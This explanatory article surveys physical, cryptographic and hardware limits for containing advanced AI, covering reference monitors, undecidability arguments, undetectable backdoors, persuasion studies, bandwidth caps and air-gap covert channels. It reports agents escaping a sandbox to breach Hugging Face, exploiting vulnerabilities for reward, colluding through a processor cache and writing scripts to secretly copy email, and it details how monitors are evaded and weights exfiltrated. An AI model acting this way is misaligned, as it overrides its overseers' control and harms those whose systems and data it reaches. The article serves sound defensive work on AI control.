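# Physical, cryptographic and hardware constraints on advanced AI

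## Why look for constraints an AI cannot break

Physical, cryptographic and hardware constraints on artificial intelligence (AI) are limits on what an AI system can do, or on what people can do with one, that do not depend on anyone's good behaviour. A computer with no network connection cannot send a message over the internet, whatever program it runs. Nobody can open a lock that opens only with a secret number unless they have the number. The two usual ways of keeping AI systems safe are training them to behave well and enclosing them in software barriers. Interest in constraints that do not rely on good behaviour has grown because both methods sometimes fail, and failures do more harm as the systems become more capable.

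In November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked the people who build advanced AI, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" Two months earlier, a United Nations scientific panel had defined "loss of control" as people no longer being able to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

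### What training and software barriers leave open

An AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. A toy model that estimates the rent of a flat as 12 times its area plus 30 times its floor number has two weights, 12 and 30. Large language models have many billions, set by a training program rather than by hand. The program runs the model on examples or tasks, scores the results and adjusts the weights so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method for making models helpful and harmless, the score comes from a second model that predicts what people would prefer.

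Training makes some acts more likely and others rarer, but it does not guarantee that a model will never do a particular thing. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023), the main statement of the case for unbreakable constraints, cites a theoretical result that if training makes an unwanted behaviour in a language model rarer without removing it, an adversary can still find prompts that bring it out. The effects of training are also stored in the model's weights, so anyone who has the weights can change those effects by retraining. Meta once gave academic researchers access to a language model, and the weights leaked within a week, after which anyone with suitable hardware could run or retrain the model.

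The score can also reward the wrong behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run at OpenAI in which agents (models that act through software tools) learned to probe their surroundings for flaws when their proper tools did not work. One agent, asked to recreate a program, exploited a vulnerability to reach the original, copied the answer and received a positive reward. Hindustan Times reports a later case in which an OpenAI agent wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that the cause was safety training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in their input.

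In a 2023 update for the UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI wrote that human feedback would not work for systems much smarter than the people supervising them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company acknowledges that it cannot yet fully rely on efforts to give models acceptable goals (alignment) to prevent harm during research, and it relies on isolation instead.

Software isolation has failed before. In July 2026, OpenAI models exploited a software vulnerability to escape a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, and then breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the test deliberately ran the models without their usual safety guardrails, so the episode is better evidence about the sandbox than about how released models behave. In September, another model reached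 the internet through a misconfigured address-lookup service.

OpenAI then searched systematically for flaws in its own barriers by having its strongest models attack them, according to its October 2026 post *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) and found vulnerabilities in almost every service that still had some outside connection. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that agents in supposedly isolated tasks also exchanged messages through a processor's cache, a small, fast memory. This is an example of a covert channel, a communication path that nobody designed for that purpose. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and added monitoring for collusion. It now trains its most capable models without live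 internet access.

These are the company's findings about its own systems. Defenders can fix the flaws that friendly agents find, but nobody knows how many remain. A defender's confidence in ordinary software rests on the last search for flaws, and a more capable searcher may find ones that search missed.

### The proposed answer

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro, a researcher at Beneficial AI Research, point out that no AI, however intelligent, can break a law of nature, prove a false theorem or, except by extraordinary luck, guess a long random key. They would use these limits by building hardware that carries out dangerous operations only after receiving a machine-checkable proof of safety.

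A mathematical proof that something is impossible applies only while its assumptions hold. If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Each domino covers one white and one black square, but the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain. Someone with a saw could still cover the board by cutting a domino in half. The theorem remains true, but it assumes that the dominoes stay whole.

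Omohundro's side of the proposal included this warning early on. Self-Aware Systems' *we can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013) says that theorems are only as good as the models behind them, and that a system with a motive to break its constraints would look for places where the model differs from reality. It gives the example of a virtual machine that extracted a secret decryption key from another, apparently separate one. The cache messages of 2026 were a similar surprise.

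A secret key, which is a number that a computer picks at random from an enormous range, offers a different sort of limit. A key of ten binary digits has 1,024 possible values, which a program can try in an instant, but every added digit doubles the work. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, calculated that guessing a key of 256 digits, a common length, would take about 6 × 10<sup>47</sup> years on average, even if each of the world's 8 billion people ran a 128-core processor that tried three billion keys per second on every core. This figure covers only blind guessing and would not apply to an attacker who had a mathematical shortcut or a stolen key.

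Tegmark and Omohundro go further and argue that proof is the only path to control. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement that holds in every situation a set of axioms allows has a proof from those axioms, and a computer has only finitely many states. So if a system has no proof of safety, some course of events violates the safety property, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may well find it. The argument depends heavily on the adversary being able to find it. A correct guess at a 256-digit key exists, so nobody can prove that a forgery will never happen, but searching for the key is hopeless. For that kind of lock, one can prove at most a bound on the attacker's chances, under stated assumptions.

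Later proposals state such assumptions at the outset. Wang and colleagues assume an AI that has complete knowledge and the worst possible intentions but attacks only through software and networks. In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also treat the model as the adversary, and assume that it cannot bypass the component that checks its actions or tamper with that component's memory.

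### A missing cable, a sealed envelope and a signed meter reading

Physical constraints withhold something that an act requires, such as power, a connection or enough time for a signal to travel. An air-gapped machine, for example, has no connection to outside networks. Software cannot create the missing connection, although a forgotten radio chip or a person willing to carry data on a memory stick could provide one. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would mean stationing research teams at sites around the world, and that he questioned whether the added security would justify the cost. To soften the loss of live internet access, OpenAI uses a large store of saved web pages that models can browse during training.

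Cryptographic constraints rest on missing information. If someone seals a written prediction in an envelope and leaves it on a table in front of guests, the guests cannot read it and the writer cannot change it. Cryptography achieves the same with numbers, because reading or changing the prediction would require a calculation too long for anyone to carry out.

Hardware constraints put a check inside a device that is hard to alter. For example, an electricity meter can sign every reading with a key stored inside it. The supplier can then verify that the reading came from that meter and that nobody changed it on the way, even though the meter is in the customer's house. This fails if the customer extracts the key. It also fails if he runs a wire around the meter, because the signed reading then leaves out the diverted current. The meter needs cryptography for its signature and a strong case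 to protect its key, so in practice the families of constraints depend on one another.

### The working parts

Suppose an AI company promises a regulator to run only one approved model. To run it, the company needs the model's weights and also accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that perform thousands of calculations at once, where an ordinary processor performs only a few. Advanced AI requires many of these chips and few companies can make them, which is why Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, regard them as a natural place to attach guarantees.

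The regulator has to recognise the approved model without keeping a copy, which it can do with a hash function. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short number of fixed length that serves as a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same number, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. For a good hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to construct two different files with the same number.

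If the company wants to fix its choice of model today but keep it secret until next year, it can publish a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. One simple method is to hash the data together with a long random number. When the company later reveals both, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. The random number matters most when the content is easy to guess. Without it, anyone could uncover a committed prediction of an election winner by hashing each candidate's name.

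A digital signature shows where a message came from. The signer holds a private key for producing signatures and publishes a matching public key that can only check them. For example, a phone may install an update only after checking its signature against the manufacturer's public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly these data, but not that the data are true.

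When a computer starts, a chip can check the first program, which checks the operating system, which checks the applications. The chip is the root of trust, the smallest hardware part that everyone has to trust without a check. It allows a device to provide attestation, a signed report of its identity and of the software it has loaded. An accelerator would sign its identity and the hash of its software and send them to the regulator, who would compare the hash with an approved list.

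### Preventing, detecting and raising the cost

A lead seal on an electricity meter shows an inspector that someone has opened it, but does not prevent them from doing so. A meter that erases its key when the case opens also stops the intruder from producing signed readings. Petrie and Aarne make the same distinction for accelerators. A tamper-evident enclosure, which shows signs of opening, is enough to verify what a developer has done, because a developer who wants to cheat in secret will fear exposure. A promise about the future requires a tamper-responding enclosure, which disables the chip before anyone can get around the rules, because a state that has decided to break an agreement openly will not mind a broken seal.

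The value of detection depends on what can happen before somebody responds. According to Hindustan Times, the intrusion at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own side only on July 19. Wang and colleagues make the same point on a shorter scale, noting that a person needs at least a tenth of a second to begin a movement, and a processor core executes hundreds of millions of instructions in that time. An alarm comes too late if the harm is quick and irreversible, but it may be enough if the harm takes months of computing on thousands of chips.

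Many protections only make an attack more expensive, without preventing or detecting it. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an adversary who spends enough energy can probably destroy any piece of hardware. If the device erases its keys first, the attacker is left with a dead device, though a vandal can use the same mechanism to shut down equipment on purpose. Expense is a stronger deterrent when the attacker must repeat it for each device. A state may be able to afford to open one chip in a laboratory, but opening ten thousand, each with its own key, is much harder. A method that works remotely on all of them at once removes this protection.

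### Constraining the machine and constraining its owners

One of the two purposes of these tools is to constrain the AI itself. The adversary is then a program, possibly a brilliant one, and the people who run the data centre are defenders. Wang and colleagues can leave physical attacks on hardware out of their analysis because software cannot physically tamper with hardware itself. But an AI may get people to act for it. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that advanced systems will be able to persuade, bribe or blackmail people, and they consider it dangerous for a small group to be able to authorise something catastrophic.

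The other purpose is to constrain the people or states that run the AI. They own the building and have time to take a chip apart. Petrie and Aarne's designs for this case are meant to let developers, including rival states under a treaty, show that they keep to agreed limits without revealing how they build their models, because there may be no inspector whom all sides would trust with that information. The device therefore has to resist physical attack, and its designers also have to convince the owner that it contains no back door for spying.

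A constraint that hampers an AI may not restrain the people who control it. Cutting an AI's network cable makes it harder for the AI to get out, but doesn't stop an owner from reconnecting it. Tegmark and Omohundro hope to restrain both with one mechanism. If accelerators ran only programs that carry a proof of compliance, neither a rogue system nor a malicious user with leaked weights could use the accelerators to do what the rules forbid.

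For either purpose, a designer begins by writing down exactly what must hold, and against whom. The designer then considers physical limits on power, bandwidth and distance, chooses cryptography that might withstand an AI able to find new attacks, and selects methods for committing to a model and proving which computation took place. Chips that report what they are running apply these methods in the data centre, and sealed chips that can refuse to run add enforcement. A checkpoint controls which actions reach the outside world by letting through only those with a proof or a signature. The designer then has to combine the layers and search for weaknesses they share before anyone can judge how far an AI is really unable to break the constraints.

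## Stating what must hold, and against whom

A hypothetical data centre draws 100 megawatts (MW) of power and holds about 70,000 accelerators. Each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, networking and other overhead. The data centre runs a model with one trillion weights (parameters). Each weight takes up eight bits, or one byte, so the model fills one terabyte (TB), which fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

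Suppose the owner of an AI announces that it cannot escape the building where it runs. Nobody can judge this claim, because "escape" might mean that a copy of the weights leaves the building, that the running model takes over a computer elsewhere, or only that it persuades an employee to do something for it. The owner also hasn't said whether the claim still holds if an employee is dishonest, or how long it holds.

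For outsiders to judge a claim, it must specify the property that must hold, the adversary and their access, the adversary's resources, the period covered, and whether the defenders prevent a breach or only detect it. If they only detect it, the claim must also specify how soon. Makers of safes have long sold their products this way. For example, a safe may be rated to resist a skilled burglar with ordinary power tools for 30 minutes. This is less impressive than "unbreakable", but it lets a buyer work out how quickly the guards have to arrive.

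Designers have to define the threat before they design the system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports a specialist panel's advice to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel assumed a malicious user who could write and run any program on the machine, which is close to the position of an AI agent today. Teams of friendly attackers had broken into every system they were known to have tried. But Anderson pointed out that even if a team had failed, the Air Force still would not have known whether the system was secure.

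### What can stand behind a claim

A claim that a constraint must hold has the strongest support when it rests on a law of nature. No software can make the 70,000 accelerators run at full power on a 10 MW supply. Such a claim fails only if someone has the facts wrong, for instance by overlooking a second power line.

Information theory can be nearly as strong. Suppose someone adds a secret random digit to each digit of a four-digit PIN, drops any carried tens and writes down only the result. A thief who finds the note learns nothing about the PIN, even with unlimited computing power, because all 10,000 PINs fit the note equally well. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security. The protection ends if the thief also finds the random digits, and it weakens if the owner uses the same digits for a second PIN.

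Most cryptography in daily use rests on a hardness assumption, the unproven belief that nobody can feasibly solve a certain mathematical problem. A computer can quickly multiply two prime numbers of several hundred digits, but nobody has published a fast method for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product, or proved that none exists. Wang and colleagues assume that the adversary is an infinitely intelligent AI, which would be more likely than anyone else to find such a method.

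Everything else, including operating systems, firewalls and chip enclosures, depends on engineering quality, and the evidence for that quality comes from reviews, tests and the record of past failures. A machine-checked proof can provide stronger evidence for a small program, but not for the hardware it runs on.

Most claims need several kinds of support, and each claim should be graded by its weakest essential part. For example, an electricity meter's signatures are no more trustworthy than the case that protects its key.

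### Four adversaries

The same AI can be harmless or dangerous depending on what it can reach and who is working for it. Four cases cover most of the possibilities.

| Adversary | What it can use | What the designer can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| An AI acting only through its outputs | Text, code or commands that pass through a channel the defenders control | The surrounding software, the network, the hardware and the staff |
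| An AI with network access | Connections to other computers, and any flaw in whatever answers | The hardware, the building and the staff |
| An AI with a human helper at the machine | All of this, and a person who can plug in a cable or carry out a memory card | The rest of the staff, sealed hardware, and locks that need several people |
| The operator or state that owns the machine | The building, its staff, laboratories, spare chips and years of time | Physics, mathematics, sealed hardware and outside inspectors |

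An AI can move down the table during an attack, as OpenAI's models did when they escaped from their sandbox in July 2026. A claim that covers only the first row is therefore worth little unless something else keeps the AI in that row.

Wang and colleagues make their claim for the second row. They exclude physical attacks and assume that the AI is on a physically separate device from the equipment it controls, such as a car's steering and brakes, and that humans can write safety rules adequate for the foreseeable risks. Their system is meant to guarantee that every command obeys the rules, so the guarantee does not cover dangers that the rules leave out.

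A helper can act well before the attack. Anderson worried that any programmer who maintained the operating system could insert a trap door, a hidden way around the controls, for somebody else to use later. The panel wanted trustworthy people to write the security functions in a controlled environment, and wanted those functions kept together in one or a few program modules.

### What a monitor can enforce

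Under the panel's main proposal, a program could not touch any data, device or other program until a check had compared the attempt with a list of what that user was allowed to do. This is the idea of a reference monitor. Anderson set three conditions for the mechanism that does the checking:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- Every access goes through it, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

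A Honeywell computer of the time met none of the three requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but did not check accesses that the operating system made on the user's behalf, for example to read or write data. The operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and attackers had already got past it several times. By the same standard, a model with a trillion weights is too large to serve as the reference monitor for another model.

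Even a monitor that meets the three conditions can enforce only some kinds of rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) identifies which. Its monitor watches a program step by step and stops it just before a forbidden step. The monitor cannot look ahead or observe what the program would have done with a different input. A rule it can enforce must therefore meet three requirements. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can make it acceptable. And every run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps, since otherwise there would be no point at which the monitor could intervene.

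Computer scientists call rules of this kind safety properties, which all require that "nothing bad happens". One of Schneider's examples is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file and, once it has, block every message.

A monitor that can only halt a program cannot guarantee that something good will happen. Once a customer has paid, it can stop a shop's program from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the program deliver, because the program can halt instead. Nor can it guarantee that nobody waits longer than ten seconds for a service, because time keeps passing after the program is halted. A monitor that can also insert actions, or suppress single actions without halting the program, can enforce somewhat more.

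For an AI, the most important rule that a monitor cannot enforce exactly is that outputs reveal nothing about a secret. Suppose a model answers a question about the weather with "mild", but would have answered "pleasant" if a certain secret bit had been 0 instead of 1. The answer gives the bit away to anyone who knows the code. A monitor cannot detect this from the answer itself, because the leak depends on what the model would have said if the bit had been different. The monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule that also prevents the leak, such as allowing no output at all, or it can limit the amount of output. Both approaches block some harmless output.

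The monitor also needs enough control to stop the program, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor's memory. Schneider warned that a rule against sending messages covers only the ways of sending that the designer has identified, and that others may be deep inside the system. OpenAI's isolated agents exchanged messages through one such channel, the processor cache.

The alternative to monitoring a program is to prove before it starts that it will never break the rule. A proof can take every possible run into account, which a monitor cannot do.

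### Whether containment is undecidable

Some researchers argue that proof is hopeless too, because of a general result about computers. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others don't.

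Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to harm. Suppose a checker could determine, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people. Take any program that might never stop, and write a second program that runs it in isolation and then does something harmful. The second program does harm exactly when the first one stops, so the checker could be used to solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. They then assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and can harm people, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

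The argument is still in use. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the proof of Rice's theorem as part of its case. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, calls complete control unattainable, but defines complete control as both predicting everything an AI will do and ensuring it meets safety requirements in every possible situation.

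The theorem is correct, but it applies to a checker that must handle every program. An engineer can build a safe bridge without being able to judge every possible steel structure, because she can choose a design she knows how to analyze. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that AI designers can start from parts they have proved to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it.

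A limit on running time also removes the undecidability. A neural network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, so in principle someone could try every input and inspect every output. This is infeasible in practice, because even a 32-character text, at eight bits per character, has as many possible versions as a 256-bit key. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as it appears and replacing it with a harmless one if it fails. An agent that calls a model repeatedly may never finish, so they would also cap the number of steps. They regard writing a check that captures what people want as the main practical difficulty.

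Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that restricted programs would not help contain a superintelligence, because people will want it to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, with the state of the world as its input. This is a serious objection to restricting the AI, but a much weaker one to restricting the gate through which it acts, because we can limit how much data a cable carries without predicting what the model will compute.

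Alfonseca and colleagues also use a demanding definition of containment, in which the control must block a program whenever it would do harm and allow it in every other case. A gate that sometimes refuses harmless actions does not meet that definition, but it may still keep people safe. They accept that approximate checks with a small error rate remain possible. Their result therefore rules out a control that classifies every program correctly, but a designer who accepts some needless refusals can still build a box and prove things about it.

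### Judging content and testing models

AI companies often place a small model in front of a large one to reject dangerous requests, and another behind it to reject dangerous answers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved limits on both kinds of filter, under cryptographic hardness assumptions. For some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones. A filter on answers can fail even if it has more computing time than the model.

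These proofs show that such models can exist, though Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct may be contrived. The proofs don't show that any current model defeats its filters in this way, but they do rule out a general guarantee from a filter that cannot look inside the model. Making the request filter as capable as the model raises a new problem, because someone then has to make sure the filter is safe.

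The result about answers matters only where harm is difficult to recognise. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that saves money by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. Where harm is easy to recognise, a filter is easy to build. A gate that passes only whole numbers from 0 to 100 can check that rule perfectly, although the check doesn't cover what people do with the numbers. A designer who wants a firm claim should therefore choose a property that a simple program can check, and treat a filter for "harmful content" as useful engineering rather than a guarantee.

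Testing a model before use can miss a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows its key change the model's output at will. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could plant a backdoor that the bank's tests would not reveal, then sell customers a service that alters a few insignificant digits in their applications so that the model always approves them.

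Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier. A tester who can only give the model inputs and look at its outputs cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. For certain simple training methods, the backdoor stays hidden even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. Both results assume that certain computational problems are hard to solve, and the second, stronger result does not cover large language models.

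A claim that a model contains no backdoor therefore cannot rest on tests alone if the adversary trained the model. The buyer could require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure, but the proof must also cover the random numbers used in training, because choosing them dishonestly is enough to plant a backdoor. Some further training by the buyer may not help, since one type of backdoor survives it. Adding random noise to the inputs can disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the secret input changes that trigger it are. External limits avoid part of this difficulty because, for example, a slow cable restricts data transfer equally whether or not the model has a backdoor.

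### Messages to people

An AI is of little use unless people can read some of its output. A monitor can check that a message is short, goes to the right person and contains no program code, but it cannot control what the reader does next.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this influence can be. In four experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems and human persuaders tried to change participants' opinions or raise money for charity. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters on a scale from 0 to 100. They also raised more than three times as much money as professional fundraisers.

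Much of the AI systems' advantage came from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received further coaching. A designer can impose the same limits, but the AI still persuades about as well as a coached champion and does not tire.

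The participants gave opinions on policy or donated small sums to charity, which is very different from a guard agreeing to connect a cable. The experiments don't show how often an AI could recruit a helper, but they make it unwise to assume that it never could. Any claim that depends on there being no helper therefore has to include that assumption explicitly. A stronger design prevents any single employee from taking the dangerous action alone.

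### Two claims that can be judged

The owner of the 100 MW data centre could make a narrower promise than "the AI cannot escape". The figures here are only examples.

> For 30 days after each inspection, no program in the building can send out more than 10 gigabytes, even if it controls every computer inside and uses all 70,000 accelerators, as long as no person helps it. This holds because a fixed circuit limits the only line out to 30,000 bits per second.

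The adversary is an AI with network access, and the claim is about prevention. At that rate the line carries about 9.7 gigabytes in 30 days, just under 1% of the model's weights. The arithmetic is certain, but whether the circuit works as described depends on engineering quality, and whether there is another way out, such as a forgotten radio chip or a covert channel, depends on how well the inspectors looked. The owner promises nothing about the content of the 9.7 gigabytes, so the AI could still send many persuasive messages.

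The owner could also make a promise about its own conduct, for example to a foreign government:

> For the next two years, if the owner runs unapproved programs on more than 700 accelerators for longer than a day, inspectors will have at least a 99% chance of finding out within a week. This holds even if the owner has free access to the building and spends $100 million on avoiding detection.

Here the adversary is the owner, and the inspectors only detect a breach. Suppose that every accelerator signs reports of what it runs with its own secret key. The claim then depends on the hardness assumption that nobody can forge the signatures, and on how well the chips are engineered to protect their keys. It also requires the inspectors to know about every accelerator in the building. A critic can test the claim against the budget, which allows about $143,000 for each of 700 chips. If a laboratory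 can extract keys for less than that per chip, including the cost of learning how, the owner can cheat and the claim is false.

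## Using physical limits on power, bandwidth and distance

The owner of the 100 MW data centre could promise that less than 1% of the model would leave the building in 30 days only because one cable was slow. Designers can base similar promises on the electricity supply, which caps how much computing a site can do, and on the speed of light, which caps how far away a device can be if it answers quickly. In each case, someone has to choose the limit's value, which determines what it prevents.

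### Power and the amount of computing

Every arithmetic operation uses energy, so a site with a fixed supply of power can perform only a limited number per day. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity devoted to useful work, and the running time.

If each of the 70,000 accelerators can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second but uses only 40% of that capacity, because chips often wait for data, together they perform 2.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful operations per second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the size above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies, then takes about 41 days and uses about 99 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

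On a 10 MW supply, only a tenth of the chips could run, and the same training would take 413 days. A government could therefore prevent such a run from finishing within a year by requiring a transformer that cannot deliver more than 10 MW. Inspectors would have to look for a second power line, generators, and other sites that share the work, but large sites are hard to hide. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW, as much power as 250,000 households use.

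A fixed power cap allows more computation each year. In the same survey of 500 systems, performance doubled every nine months and power needs doubled every year, so operations per watt grew by about 26% a year. At that rate, an owner who replaced all the chips after two years would get about 1.6 times as many operations from the same 10 MW.

Better training methods would shorten the 413-day run more than new chips would. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, two years of progress would cut the run to 52 days, or to 33 days with new chips. The estimate is rough, and their range of 5 to 14 months for the halving time gives anything from 15 to 126 days on the old chips.

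In a 2025 reanalysis, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual improvements in small experiments and surveyed others, and could explain less than a 100-fold gain out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain over the same years. They attribute most of the rest to the adoption of the transformer, a network design whose advantage grows with the amount of computing. If they are right, a developer held to a small power supply benefits less from new methods than the eight-month figure suggests, and a developer with a large one benefits more. Either way, someone has to revise the cap regularly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes more broadly that algorithmic adaptation has already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

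A cap on training also does little to stop people from using a finished model. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). Eight accelerators with enough memory for one trillion weights could in principle produce about 1,600 tokens per second on 11 kilowatts, about as much power as an electric shower uses. A power limit that delays the training of a new model by a year would therefore not hinder someone running a stolen copy of an existing one.

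### Bandwidth and what can leave

The time to send a file is its size divided by the data rate of the line. The one-terabyte model is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, so sending it takes about 93 days at one megabit per second (Mbit/s) and 2.2 hours at one gigabit per second (Gbit/s).

| What leaves | At 30,000 bits per second | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model (1 TB) | 8.5 years | 93 days | 2.2 hours |
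| Training code (10 MB) | 44 minutes | 80 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| A short message (1 kB) | 0.27 seconds | 8 milliseconds | 0.008 milliseconds |

A rate limit therefore protects large amounts of data, but it doesn't stop a password, a secret key, the main idea behind a new training method or an instruction to an accomplice from getting through, because each fits into a short message that passes almost at once.

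Compressing the model by storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the transfer time, usually with a modest loss of quality. A thief might also settle for a smaller model that imitates the large one or, if the owner started from a public model, for only the owner's changes to it. A designer should therefore estimate how small a useful copy could be. If that is a tenth of the full size, the transfer would take about nine days instead of 93.

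The best-known study of how to protect model weights from theft is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It lists 38 ways to steal a model and defines five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of tightly controlled systems. Rate limits also depend on this, because a slow connection out of one building does not protect the weights if another copy is in an office with an ordinary connection. In May 2025 Anthropic announced early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights, and said these limits help because the weights are large.

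A commercial service can't be as slow as the examples in the table. If all 70,000 accelerators answered customers, they would produce up to 14 million tokens per second. At about four bytes per token, that is one terabyte every five hours. Someone who controlled the servers could hide pieces of the model in these answers.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against this threat. It compares answers with what the model should have produced, allowing for small variations between machines doing the same calculation. On a model with 30 billion weights, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%, slowing the theft more than 200-fold, with false alarms in 0.01% of cases. If the same factor held in the data centre discussed here, the theft would take about six weeks instead of five hours.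 The method needs a checker that the attacker doesn't control.

### One-way links

Some organisations use a data diode, or one-way optical link, to remove one direction of traffic. It has a light source at one end of a glass fibre and a light detector at the other. The receiving end has no light source, so no program can send data back through the link.

The best direction for a one-way link depends on the threat. An inward link lets operators deliver questions, documents and software updates, and nothing can leave through it. Outsiders cannot attack the machines through an outward link, but the weights can leave through it at the fibre's full data rate. If the AI might try to escape, it makes sense to combine a fast inward link with a slow outward one.

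The receiver on a one-way link cannot request lost data again, so the sender has to repeat data or add enough redundancy for the receiver to repair errors. The link also does not check the content it carries, so a malicious document gets in as easily as a harmless one and could start an attack that uses a different outbound channel.

### How much leaks across an air gap

An air-gapped computer still gives off heat, sound, light and radio waves, and software that controls the computer can vary them to send data. Mordechai Guri, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, and his colleagues have measured how much information these covert channels can carry to a nearby receiver. The rates below are the highest they reported in *BitWhisper* (2015), *Fansmitter* (2016), *RAMBO* (2024) and *LED-it-GO* (2017), in that order, and the times are calculated from them.

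| Carrier | Measured rate | A 256-bit key | The 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
| Radio waves from memory | 1,000 bits per second | 0.3 seconds | 254 years |
| Indicator light on a disk drive | 4,000 bits per second | 0.06 seconds | 63 years |

An air gap protects a whole model well, even against an attacker who has every one of these channels, but it may not protect a key at all. These results came from laboratory tests on single machines, and a data centre has thousands. If a thousand machines each sent 4,000 bits per second to receivers that could tell their signals apart, the attacker would have the whole model in 23 days.

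All these channels also need a receiver within range, usually a phone, a camera or another computer that somebody brought in or that an attacker has taken over. The cheapest precautions are to keep such devices away from the machines and to shield the room, but neither prevents an employee from carrying data out on a memory card.

### Distance and the speed of light

If a server sends a question to a device and receives the answer *t* seconds later, the device is at most *c* × *t* / 2 away, where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. The division by two accounts for the round trip. For example, if the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the device is within 1,500 km of the server.

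Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of that speed, so if the signal used fibre all the way, the device is within about 1,000 km. But the owner might have a faster route, such as a microwave or satellite link, so anyone who distrusts the owner should use the larger figure.

Suppose an American exporter sells accelerators to a company in Kuala Lumpur and wants to know that nobody has moved them to China. Hainan, an island in southern China, is about 1,900 km away, so a signal would take more than 12 milliseconds to travel there and back, even at the speed of light. If a chip answers a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it is not in Hainan or anywhere farther away.

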